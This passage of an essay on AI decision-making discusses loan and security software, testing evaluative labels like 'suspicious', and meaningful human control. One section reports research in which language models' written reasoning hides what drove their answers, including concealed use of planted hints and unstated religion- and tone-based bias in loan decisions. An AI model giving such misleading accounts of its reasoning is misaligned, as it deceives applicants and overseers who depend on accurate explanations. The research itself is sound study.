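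One reply is that people can be questioned. If an officer says that she refused a loan because of a ratio of 45 per cent, her manager can ask why she approved one at 48 per cent last week. But questioning helps only if the questioner can recognise a poor reason. In an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone go ahead of them if that person added "because I have to make copies", although this is hardly a reason.

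People are also bound by the reasons they give. Even if the officer thought of the debt ratio only afterwards, she must refuse the next applicant with the same ratio or point to a relevant difference. Her rationalisation can thus become the rule she follows, and the people she deals with can rely on it. Buijsman argues more generally that other people can assess a stated reason even when the speaker is a poor judge of her own motives.

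Finally, people can be blamed. Baum and colleagues argue that the prospect of blame gives someone like Herbert a motive to take care, and that justice to someone like April is another reason to want a person who can answer for the decision. Critics reply that a machine needs no such motive because it is not lazy or spiteful. That is true, but the company that bought the machine may still be careless, and it has less reason to check the software if nobody has to answer for the result.

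These replies show why a human rationalisation is worth more than it first seems, but not that machines must always do worse. A program that applies the loan formula is bound by it more strictly than any officer. Machines are also easier to test. Researchers have given software the same 2,500 files twice, changing only a sentence about the applicant's religion. An officer given the same files twice would probably notice.

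### Language models that state their reasons

When Robbins published his argument in 2019, a system that assessed loans typically returned a score or a verdict. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, can refuse a loan and write a paragraph of reasons. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If this text is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer, the premise that machine learning supplies no reasons is out of date.

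In the simplest test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which models usually chose the suggested answer and justified it, but almost never mentioned that the hint had influenced them. Newer models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but still not faithful enough. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that such models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

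Studies of models' internal activity support the same conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Its written reasoning looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites similar findings by the AI company Anthropic about its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sometimes made up a plausible chain of reasoning for an answer it had been given.

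Planted hints are artificial, because a bank would not put the answer in the file. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models, most of them released in 2025, on hiring, university admissions and loans, which are much closer to the decisions at issue here. For the loans, they used 2,500 synthetic applications, and a program produced two versions of each that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion or how formally she wrote. The model under test decided on both versions and gave its reasons. Where the two decisions differed, another language model checked whether the reasons cited the changed feature. The researchers reported a hidden influence only if the effect was statistically significant and the reasons cited the feature in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decisions differed.

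Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions, a net difference of about 90 approvals in 2,500. Its explanations cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications with the same finances, its explanation for the refusal treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while its explanation for the approval treated the ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, and their explanations mostly did not mention tone.

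Some of these effects may come from flaws in the method. The program that rewrote the applications could change more than intended, and the model that checked the reasons matched human judges' answers 84 per cent of the time. To test the whole procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues gave one model secret biases, and the procedure found 85 per cent of them. The effects are also small, and the models' explanations discussed many other features that influenced their decisions, so the stated reasons may well be accurate for most applicants. But when an applicant reads that her debts were too high, neither she nor the loan officer can tell whether that was the real reason.

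This bears on the reply that people are bound by their reasons. An officer who called the same ratio disqualifying in one file and acceptable in another would have to explain the difference. The model gave a fluent reason each time, and only a second version of the application showed that the ratio had not decided the outcome.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each facing one kind of choice, such as between flats or between loans. Each person had randomly chosen weights for five features, such as ceiling height or natural light. The model saw 50 of each person's choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it was weighing each feature. Its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights inferred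 from its choices. Without the training, the correlation was only 0.10, so the trained model was not simply guessing what people usually want. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

The model could therefore report something about its own weights, which is what Baum and colleagues ask for. A correlation of 0.74 means that the reports account for a little over half of the variation in the real weights. This is an impressive scientific result, but an officer who has to justify one refusal would need to know whether the report in that case is right.

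Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judged explanations by whether they predict what a model will do when someone changes the prompt. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 out of 30 attempts, saying that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when the real range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused it. The researchers collected many such cases and asked another model to predict which changes would matter. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the predictions.

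Models trained on such cases became much better at predicting their own behaviour, about as good as a stronger model that read the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did find such an advantage in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, when they trained models to describe their internal features and the influence of particular words. The two studies set different tasks, and the question remains open. Karvonen and colleagues also studied written explanations, the form a refused applicant would receive. After training, a model's explanations of its behaviour helped weak readers predict what it would do, but misled strong readers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

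How faithful a model's written reasoning is also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation, but that in other cases the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A loan application with a few figures is probably one of the easier tasks, where the model could reach a decision without writing out its reasoning.

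A bank might say that none of this matters as long as the stated reason is a good one. If the applicant's debts exceed the limit, the refusal is justified however the model reached it. But if exceeding the limit is enough for a refusal, the bank can apply the limit to everyone with a hand-coded rule and does not need the model, which is Robbins's catch. If other considerations can also affect the decision, the officer needs to know which ones did, and she cannot reliably learn this from current models.

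The bank could still use a language model to read the applicant's payslips and bank statements and fill in her income, debts and missed payments. The formula would then decide. The reason given for a refusal would be the true one, because the formula alone would have made the decision. If the model misread a payslip, the applicant could see the wrong figure and correct it.

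## Evaluative judgements and why their accuracy is hard to test

When a bank uses a language model to copy an applicant's income from a payslip, anyone can check the figure against the payslip. If the bank asked the model whether the applicant was trustworthy, no document would show whether the answer was right. Robbins thinks machines should report facts such as income and leave judgements such as "trustworthy" to people.

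### Thick and thin terms

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) sorts the labels that software might give a photograph. "Man", "black bag" and "inside" are descriptive. "Suspicious" and "dangerous" are thick evaluative terms, which combine description with judgement. "Bad" is a thin evaluative term, which expresses a judgement with hardly any description.

The distinction between thick and thin terms comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If we hear that a guard acted wrongly, we learn that the speaker disapproves but not what the guard did, whereas the thick term "brutal" would tell us both, at least roughly. Thick terms are common outside morality too. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares IQ tests with tests of AI systems, counts "intelligent" and "healthy" among them, because we use both words to praise a condition as well as describe it.

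Robbins suggests that "suspicious" might combine a description, such as a solitary person in a ski mask loitering and biting their fingernails, with the evaluation "bad". But different speakers can apply the word on very different grounds. He imagines a white neighbourhood whose residents keep calling the police about a suspicious person. If their only ground is that the person is black, they have forced someone into an encounter with the police and signalled that people who look like that are unwanted. Robbins wants whoever uses the word to be accountable for their grounds.

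Robbins proposes confining machines to descriptive outputs. An airport camera could report that a man is "loitering" and "solitary", and a guard would decide whether that was suspicious. The guard might notice that the man is holding flowers and watching the arrivals door. If the camera reported only "suspicious", the guard would not know what to look for. Robbins adds that people would then lose control of more than the single case, because the software would also determine which facts count as grounds for suspicion.

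Williams doubted that anyone can neatly separate the description in a thick term from the judgement. He thought an observer can learn to predict how people will use such a term without sharing their values, but only by grasping in imagination the point of judging things that way. If he was right, no list of descriptive outputs is equivalent to "suspicious", and the guard must still make that judgement after reading the camera's report.

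### Four reasons against machine evaluation

In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Robbins gives four reasons for the restriction: nobody can say how effective an evaluating machine is, machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, they would be in a position to change our values, and current AI cannot provide the considerations that would justify its evaluations. In the abstract for a planned talk on the same theme, Robbins (2022) said people should be able to prove a machine's efficacy "in principle", so his first reason goes beyond the expense or difficulty of testing.

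Robbins's argument about moral agency is that calling someone suspicious is a kind of accusation, and a machine cannot take the blame for a false one. Robbins had earlier argued, with Aimee van Wynsberghe, against building machines that reason morally, and the philosophers Formosa and Ryan replied that there are strong reasons to go on developing them responsibly. A simpler objection is that a guard who adopts the camera's verdict can take the blame for it, much as a doctor answers for relying on a thermometer. Robbins would have to reply that the guard can't responsibly adopt a verdict whose grounds she does not know, but the argument would then depend on the missing considerations rather than on the machine's lack of moral agency.

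Machines' lack of agency might also count against their descriptive outputs. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if machines cannot be responsible for what they do, this affects when people may treat their outputs, which would include a camera's report of loitering, as reasons to believe something. Robbins can answer that the guard need not rely on the report, because she can look at the footage.

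Over time, guards who watch the software label thousands of travellers may come to think that suspicious people look like the ones it picks. The word "suspicious" would still be negative, but what it describes would shift towards whatever the software had learned. This could well happen, but we could confirm it only by observing guards. A purely descriptive system might have a similar effect. If the camera reports only people who stand still, guards may start to regard standing still as an offence.

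The fourth reason repeats the argument from opacity. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) ranks such arguments among the strongest in favour of human decision-makers, though she also offers a reason to doubt them. The efficacy reason doesn't depend on the argument from opacity, because even a machine that stated its considerations perfectly might apply a label whose accuracy nobody could test.

### What a test of accuracy needs

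To measure how often a system is right, testers must compare its outputs with facts they have established without relying on the system. For example, if software classifies a mole as malignant, a laboratory can check the result by examining the tissue. If the laboratory copied the software's result into its report instead, the two would always agree, even when the software was wrong.

With such a check, testers can calculate how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose that 100 people in a country of 10 million are plotting an attack, and that software flags 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the 9,999,900 innocent people.

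True alarms: 0.99 × 100 = 99

False alarms: 0.01 × 9,999,900 = 99,999

Share of alarms that are right: 99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.001

The software correctly classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of innocent people, but only about one alarm in a thousand is right. Innocent people outnumber plotters by almost 100,000 to one, so the 1 per cent of them who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the plotters. For half the alarms to be right, the software could flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000.

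The same arithmetic applies to real programs. The US National Security Agency used a program called SKYNET to search phone records for terrorists. Adrian Yee reports in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis* that leaked slides gave SKYNET's false positive rate as 0.18 per cent. The agency tracked more than 55 million phones in Pakistan. If nearly all their owners were innocent, that rate would mean about 99,000 false alarms.

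This is a serious objection to such software, but it depends on having an outcome that can be checked. The figures of 99 per cent and 1 per cent are meaningful because someone is either plotting an attack or not, and a thorough enough investigation could find out which.

Suppose the software looks for suspicious people instead. Investigators could follow all 10 million and still not know how many were suspicious, because finding out who was guilty doesn't tell them whom it was reasonable to suspect. A man in a ski mask outside a bank may be waiting for a lift to the mountains, but a guard would have good grounds to suspect him until she found that out. A plotter may do nothing suspicious at all.

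A company could advertise that its cameras detect suspicious behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. Most likely, it would have paid people to label video clips, and the software would have given the same labels to 95 per cent of the clips. The figure would then measure how well the software reproduces those people's judgements, including their prejudices.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Unlike "suspicious", "high-risk" contains a prediction. A judge who calls a prisoner high-risk means, at least in part, that he is likely to do serious harm if released. If the judge keeps him in prison, nobody finds out whether he would have done that harm, and he cannot show that he wouldn't have.

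Suppose a court detains 1,000 people on the software's advice and none of them commits a crime on the street. The result would be the same whether all 1,000 were dangerous or none were. The court sees how the people it releases behave, but the software rated them low-risk, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the people it detained.

One remedy is to release some people at random. If the court freed 100 of the 1,000 and 30 of them committed a serious offence, the best estimate would be that about 300 of the whole group would do so if released and about 700 would not. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 21 to 39 per cent. The court would also have to release people it believes to be dangerous.

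Comparing judges can provide some of the same information without an experiment. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 reoffend. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 120 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 200 more, those 200 include the 60 additional reoffenders. So 30 per cent of the defendants whom only the strict judge would detain reoffend when released. If the software labels these defendants high-risk, its users have some idea how often the label is right.

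The comparison fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how much danger to accept, because the lenient judge's 800 would then not include all of the strict judge's 600. It also gives no information about the 200 defendants whom both judges detain, who probably have the highest scores. Still, both methods weaken the claim that nobody can test evaluative outputs, because they recover part of the missing evidence for "high-risk", a label Robbins would have to treat as untestable in principle.

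Random checks help much less with terrorism. In the example with 100 plotters, investigators who thoroughly checked 10,000 people at random would probably find no plotter and learn almost nothing about how many the software had missed. Robbins lists the rarity of attacks among the problems of efficacy in counter-terrorism. But rarity is a practical obstacle that also affects descriptive outputs. Software that detects a very rare explosive, for example, is hard to test in real use, although testers can at least try it on samples.

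### Substitutes for the outcome

Perhaps the testers should judge the label against something they can measure, such as a confirmed offence. Researchers have done this with COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with untrained people they recruited online. The recruits saw seven facts about each defendant and predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. A simple formula using only two facts, the defendant's age and criminal history, did equally well.

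That finding is useful to know about a system that labels people as risks, and it shows that such labels can be tested. But the substitute is not quite what the judge cares about, because official records contain only the offences that the authorities discover. Someone who lives in a heavily policed district is therefore more likely to have a record that confirms a prediction of reoffending than someone who does the same things elsewhere.

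A substitute is more convincing when it comes from outside the institution that uses the score. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) discusses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child maltreatment by the risk that the child will be removed from home. Removal is an official decision, so a score that predicted it perfectly might only reproduce the officials' habits. Researchers therefore checked whether children with higher scores were also more likely to go to hospital later with an injury, and they were. Injury is an imperfect sign of maltreatment, since a neglected child may never need a hospital and a well-cared-for child may have an accident, but hospitals do not decide whether to treat an injury based on the family's score.

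The gap between the label and any substitute is larger for "suspicious". An officer who stops people at random and happens to catch a thief had no good grounds for suspicion, but a test based on confirmed offences would count the stop as a success. Redefining "suspicious" as "likely to be carrying stolen goods" would make the software testable, but only by changing what it is meant to detect, so the objection narrows Robbins's claim more than it refutes it. The objection also suggests that anyone who sells a detector of suspicious people should have to name the outcome it predicts.

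### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced this difficulty because they cannot measure intelligence or anxiety directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the intended concept and not something that merely correlates with it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, which says this question arises whenever people interpret a test as measuring a quality they cannot define by a direct measurement. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, agrees that validation is especially difficult where there are no observable labels that everyone accepts, but treats this as a reason to combine several sources of evidence.

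The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists six types of evidence from the psychologist Samuel Messick. Machine learning engineers are most familiar with one of them, predicting an external outcome. For the airport camera, testers could also ask whether the behaviour it reacts to has anything to do with suspicion, and whether a sound theory connects that behaviour with planning an attack. They could then ask whether its scores relate to one another as the parts of the concept do, whether it works at other airports, and who is harmed by its mistakes. A camera that reacts to skin colour would fail the first of these tests, and testers could establish this without knowing what any traveller was planning.

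*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) turns part of this into a procedure for testing language models that grade text. Testers make some edits that leave the quality being graded unchanged, so the grade should stay the same, and others that alter it, so the grade should change. The size of the edit doesn't matter, since changing two words can alter what a text claims and rewriting a whole paragraph may not. The grader gets a separate score for each type of edit, because a grader that never changed its grade would score perfectly on the first type and fail the second.

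Testers could do the same with the camera. They could film an actor waiting by a wall, then film a second actor with a different skin colour doing exactly the same thing. The label should be the same for both actors, but it should change if the first actor then tries the handles of several locked doors. Arcuschin and colleagues used the first kind of test when they changed only an applicant's religion.

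These methods count against Robbins's statement that people "cannot" evaluate such machines for efficacy. People can show, sometimes quite easily, that a system applies a thick term badly. Showing how well it applies the term is harder, because the camera might pass every test its testers thought of and still react to something irrelevant that they never varied.

The tests also depend on people to set the right answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses human annotators to set the correct verdict for some edits, because the text alone does not settle it. *Making Intelligence* argues that values enter earlier, when researchers define what they are measuring and choose a standard of validity. If two cities disagree about whether begging is suspicious, the same camera can be valid in one and invalid in the other. So a thick term can be tested only against a judgement that people have already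 made. Robbins could accept this, since he wants people to keep control of that judgement.

### Whether anyone can measure "terrorist"

Yee applies these ideas to software that identifies terrorists or predicts attacks. He thinks observers with different values can agree on every fact about a violent act and still disagree about whether it was terrorism, whereas anyone can measure how tall a person is. He cites a review of more than 100 definitions that found at most one common element, the production of violence. A 2014 Saudi law counted calls for atheist thought as terrorism.

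The definition of terrorism changes what the software finds. The Global Terrorism Database, which many researchers use, counts only acts by non-state groups. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, state forces killed civilians in nearly twice as many incidents as non-state groups did. A model trained on the database would miss all the killings by state forces, however closely they resembled those by non-state groups. The definition has also changed over time. People first applied the word "terrorism" to the French revolutionary government, so a model trained on that usage would miss most of the attacks that people now call terrorism.

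Accuracy can still be measured under one definition, even when people disagree about which definition is right. A state can fix the meaning by statute, and a court can decide who meets it. Yee accepts that the term has justified uses in narrow contexts, such as identifying al-Qaeda members who have been proven to have committed violence. His argument shows that testing the software cannot settle whether the definition was good. People who reject the definition will also reject the accuracy figure, and they may include the citizens of the country where the state uses the software.

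Some of his other evidence points to a problem that exists under any definition. Unknown perpetrators committed nearly half of the attacks in the database between 2002 and 2019. A model can therefore learn what terrorists are like only from those who were identified, and they may differ from the rest. Robbins similarly warns that an agency should hesitate to use software on far-right extremists if it was trained on the phone activity of al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

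Yee is less convincing when he compares the results of different models. One model predicted the type of weapon used in an attack with 95 per cent accuracy, while another, which predicted where attacks would happen, had a false positive rate as high as 21 per cent. Predicting location is a different and probably harder task, so the contrast does not show that the models give conflicting results about terrorism.

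He also describes how officials can corrupt the record of outcomes. In the years before 2012, the US government routinely counted men and boys of military age killed by drones as combatants by default, not as civilians. Under that rule, a strike on the wrong man would normally be recorded as a success, and software tested against such records could look very accurate. Somebody could have checked whether the dead were combatants, but the people who kept the records assumed they were.

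Yee concludes that states should use machine learning at most to find specific people whom they already know to be terrorists. Software could look for Osama bin Laden's face without any theory of what a terrorist is. This use fits Robbins's restriction well, because "this is the man in the photograph" is a descriptive output, and people have already judged him to be a terrorist. Such tools can still be inaccurate. Nexus 7, which the US military used to track known individuals and groups in Iraq and Afghanistan, was at best 70 per cent accurate, but the military could at least measure its accuracy.

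### Judgements inside descriptions

Robbins's example of a descriptive output, "loitering", is partly evaluative. Calling someone a loiterer usually implies that they have no good reason to be there, so people don't use the word for a passenger waiting at a bus stop. A guard who reads "loitering" therefore receives a mild accusation along with the description.

He can repair the example by having the camera report only how long someone has stayed within the same two metres, as in his Delta interview. The objection therefore only narrows his proposal by requiring designers to replace words like "loitering" with measurements. They would still have to decide what to measure. If the camera reports ski masks and bitten fingernails but never flowers or a child's hand, the facts will give the guard a one-sided picture. But people would have chosen what the camera reports, and others could read their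 selection and object to it.

A harder problem for the proposal is that an evaluative output can be testable and a factual one can be hard to test. "Healthy" is a thick term, and "malignant" arguably is too, since it describes cells and also classes them as a threat to the patient. Yet Robbins allows software to call a mole malignant, because a biopsy can check the result. The claim "this man intends to attack the airport tomorrow" is factual, but if the police arrest him tonight, it may be as hard to verify as any judgement of risk.

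Robbins could reply that "malignant" has an agreed microscopic definition, so nobody's values are involved when the software applies it. That seems right, but it means the software is permissible because people have settled the standard and can check the result, which weakens the general rule against machine evaluation. As far as efficacy is concerned, a rule against outputs that nobody can check would work better, and it would also cover the statement about the man's intentions.

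### Untested human judgement

If a camera's accuracy at spotting suspicious people can't be measured, neither can a guard's. A guard who stops a nervous traveller may learn that he was afraid of flying, but she hears nothing more about the calm travellers she let through. In *I Just Evaluated 200 Applications*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht (2026) describes having the same doubt about his own judgements. He had assessed 30 students for an award and sorted 200 job applications by reading the files and making "gut calls". He had little confidence in the results and wondered whether it had been responsible to do the work without AI.

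This objection is more serious than the one about loitering. The efficacy reason alone would rule out the guard as well as the camera. To prefer the guard, Robbins must rely on his other reasons, above all that she can state her considerations and that others can judge them.

People still have one advantage in efficacy. A guard with a foolish idea of what is suspicious affects only the travellers at her own gate, and the guard at the next gate may have a different idea. If every airport buys the same camera system, they will all judge a traveller by the same foolish idea, much as one employer after another judged Kyle Behm by the same personality test.

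The lack of a test also weakens the usual argument for using machines. Cox describes an argument that people have no right to a human decision, only to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. A clinic can test whether its doctors or its software judge moles better. But an airport that wants to replace its guards with a camera that picks out suspicious travellers has no accuracy figure for either, so it cannot claim that the camera's accuracy would make travellers better off.

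## What "meaningful human control" means and who disputes it

A guard who detains everyone the camera picks out will not stop any of its mistakes, even though she is present and makes the final decision. This weakens a defense the airport could offer for its guards even without an accuracy figure, which is that a person remains in control and can stop a mistake and answer for it.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had the same worry about soldiers. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, bases the demand for control on two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that people who press "fire" when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, are not really in control. A rule based only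 on the first premise would allow any arrangement in which a person presses the button.

Roff and Moyes then list what gives people control over a technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its operators can find out which goals and reasoning it followed. Its users need accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and where it will operate. Someone must start the process while that information is current, and people must be able to intervene in time. Identifiable people must also face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

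Some of these elements are less strict than they sound. "In time" may mean picoseconds or days, and Roff and Moyes allow another machine to intervene when events move too fast for a person. Predictability depends on the setting as well as the machine, since software that recognises tanks in open country may behave unpredictably in a town. Roff and Moyes do not say how much of each element is enough, because they regard that as a political decision. They use the word "meaningful" mainly to signal that governments and campaigners still have to define the concept together.

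This openness helped the phrase spread. Abbink and colleagues suggest that governments liked it because it did not rule out every autonomous weapon, people without technical training could understand it, and nobody had to define "autonomy" first.

### The responsibility gap

Accountability is especially hard to secure when a machine learns. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict what it will do. If the machine keeps learning in use, neither can predict its behavior, so it may be unfair to blame either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

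Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He claimed that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, the commander did not choose these targets, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Much of the later work on meaningful human control tries to describe conditions under which somebody would be responsible.

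The law can always find someone to pay for a harm, since some forms of liability require little more than a causal connection with it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. If a court convicted whoever happened to be sitting in a self-driving car when it hit someone, the public would have a person to blame, but the responsibility gap would remain.

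People may also want different things from whoever is responsible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes three senses of responsibility: being open to blame, being able to explain the decision, and having made a decision that expresses one's own values. On his account, Herbert, the manager whose biased software advised against April, is responsible in none of these senses. He is not to blame for the discrimination, he cannot explain it, and it does not show that he is prejudiced. April might get some satisfaction if the company accepted the blame, but she still wouldn't know why it had rejected her.

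Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp distinguishes two worries that the term can cover: that nobody is responsible, and that somebody is but we cannot find out who. If 50 engineers at six suppliers worked on a system, it may be clear that one of them is at fault but not which one. Good records would help identify that person, even if the sceptics are right that someone is always responsible.

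### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. According to the theory, the process that leads to an action must be the person's own and must be responsive to reasons. A process is responsive to reasons if a person using it would recognise strong reasons to act differently and would act on them in a wide enough range of cases.

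Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in trouble in the street and know she should help, but be unable to go outside. Her own mind keeps her indoors, but it does not respond to the reason she recognises. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but through a process somebody else planted. By contrast, people who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin have made the coin part of their own way of deciding, so they can't blame it for the result.

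Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from minds to machines. They treat the machine, its users and the organisation around it as one system through which people act, and they set two necessary conditions for control over that system.

The tracking condition requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and that people be able to demonstrate and verify that it does. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain has stopped this year's Wimbledon final and the broadcaster is showing last year's instead. You see Roger Federer win match point and conclude that he is this year's champion, and he does go on to win this year too. Your belief is true and well grounded, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed the same if he had lost.

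For a military system that looks for children near a target, tracking the facts requires that:

- if there were no children, the system would not report any;
- if there were children, the system would report them.

The system must also track the reasons for and against acting. If the presence of children is a reason to call off an attack, the attack must stop when the system detects children. A system that gets the right answer by luck does not meet this condition. Neither does a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

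Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace the crash back to the decision to drink.

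The same person must meet both parts. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon often mistakes farmers for fighters, but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commanders accept that they are responsible for using the weapon, but think it works better than it does. Each group has only half of the required understanding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

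### Control with nobody watching

A system can satisfy the tracking condition with nobody watching it, because the condition concerns what the system would do if the facts or reasons were different. For example, the bank's program with the hand-coded limit of 40 per cent can process applications overnight. It accepts an applicant whose debt ratio is 30 per cent and would have refused her at 50 per cent. If the staff decide that 45 per cent is a fairer limit, they change one number in the program and its decisions change accordingly. They understand the rule and know that they must answer for it, so the bank also satisfies the tracing condition.

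The overnight program still fails the applicant who has paid off her car loan, because it responds to her file and not to her actual debts. Letting applicants correct their figures would improve tracking more than having an employee watch the screen all night, because the employee would see the same file. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that how often a system may be wrong and still count as tracking the facts depends on the context.

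Changing a system's surroundings can also help keep it under control. A car that cannot cope safely with cyclists may be under control on a road closed to them. Wood (2025) similarly defends some weapons that operate without supervision, if people limit their use beforehand.

Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They think both conditions for meaningful control hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander is plainly guilty. They may be right about blame, but their view implies that a government could have full control of a system that persecutes people.

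### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the relevant reasons belong to people, who may be operators, designers or lawmakers. In a welfare office, the manager may want to recover money quickly, while the law requires the office to pay everyone who qualifies. A system can follow one and ignore the other, so whether it counts as under meaningful human control depends on whose reasons we choose.

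Veluwenkamp traces part of the difficulty to the word "reason". If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, her belief is what philosophers call a motivating reason. She has no normative reason, which is a fact that actually counts in favour of an action. Several writers on meaningful human control describe systems as tracking people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

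He argues that this cannot be right if the account rests on Fischer and Ravizza. A drug addict acts on her desires every time she takes the drug, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. A system under meaningful control must therefore track normative reasons. On this reading, the unlawful attack fails the tracking condition because nothing justified it, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who treat it as a central case, say that it passes.

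Veluwenkamp's reading creates a further problem if utilitarians are right that everyone has reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. Any moral reason the operator has would then also be a reason for the designer, so we couldn't discover who is responsible by asking whose reasons the system followed. He prefers to solve this by using the tracing condition alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to judge how the system behaves. This seems sensible, because a system can do the right thing without anyone being ready to answer for it.

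Kozlovski doubts that systems should track only normative reasons. He imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The addict has no good reason to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Designers could deal with this by deciding beforehand which matters the car may consider and excluding the passenger's choice of destination.

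### Reasons that do not settle the choice

Kozlovski mainly objects that even a complete list of good reasons may not show which option is best. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, yet they are not equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, and for most people it would not.

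Some designers hope to avoid such cases by ranking reasons. One proposal would have a car give its driver control when she asks for it, but take control back if she fails to brake for an obstacle, because safety ranks above her wish to drive. That works when one reason clearly outweighs another, but an officer whose unpaid soldiers have mutinied faces a harder choice. The officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and must weigh justice against speed and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could give each consideration a number and add them up, but Kozlovski thinks this would make the reasons seem more precise than they are.

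He sees a similar problem for tracing when it relies on explanations. Suppose a system recommends giving a donated organ to patient A, and explains that A is younger. If patient B is more urgently ill and the reasons don't favour either patient overall, A's age alone cannot justify the choice. The doctor also needs to know how the system's designers chose to weigh youth against urgency. One remedy is to have the system make no recommendation in such cases, but the system would be of little use if these cases were common.

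The objection applies unevenly to welfare fraud. The law defines fraud, so the reasons will often settle whether a claimant committed it, but they may not settle how quickly to recover money from someone who made a careless mistake and needs the benefit to pay the rent. There may be no correct answer to the second question for a machine to track until someone with the authority to choose one does so. That person can then be asked to defend the choice.

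### Turning the conditions into a design

Engineers cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes four more practical properties. One of its examples is a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews by the candidates' words, tone of voice and facial expressions. The system does not explain the scores to the candidates or the employer.

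1. The designers state where the system may operate, in moral as well as technical terms. A hammer can injure people, but nobody should use it for that.
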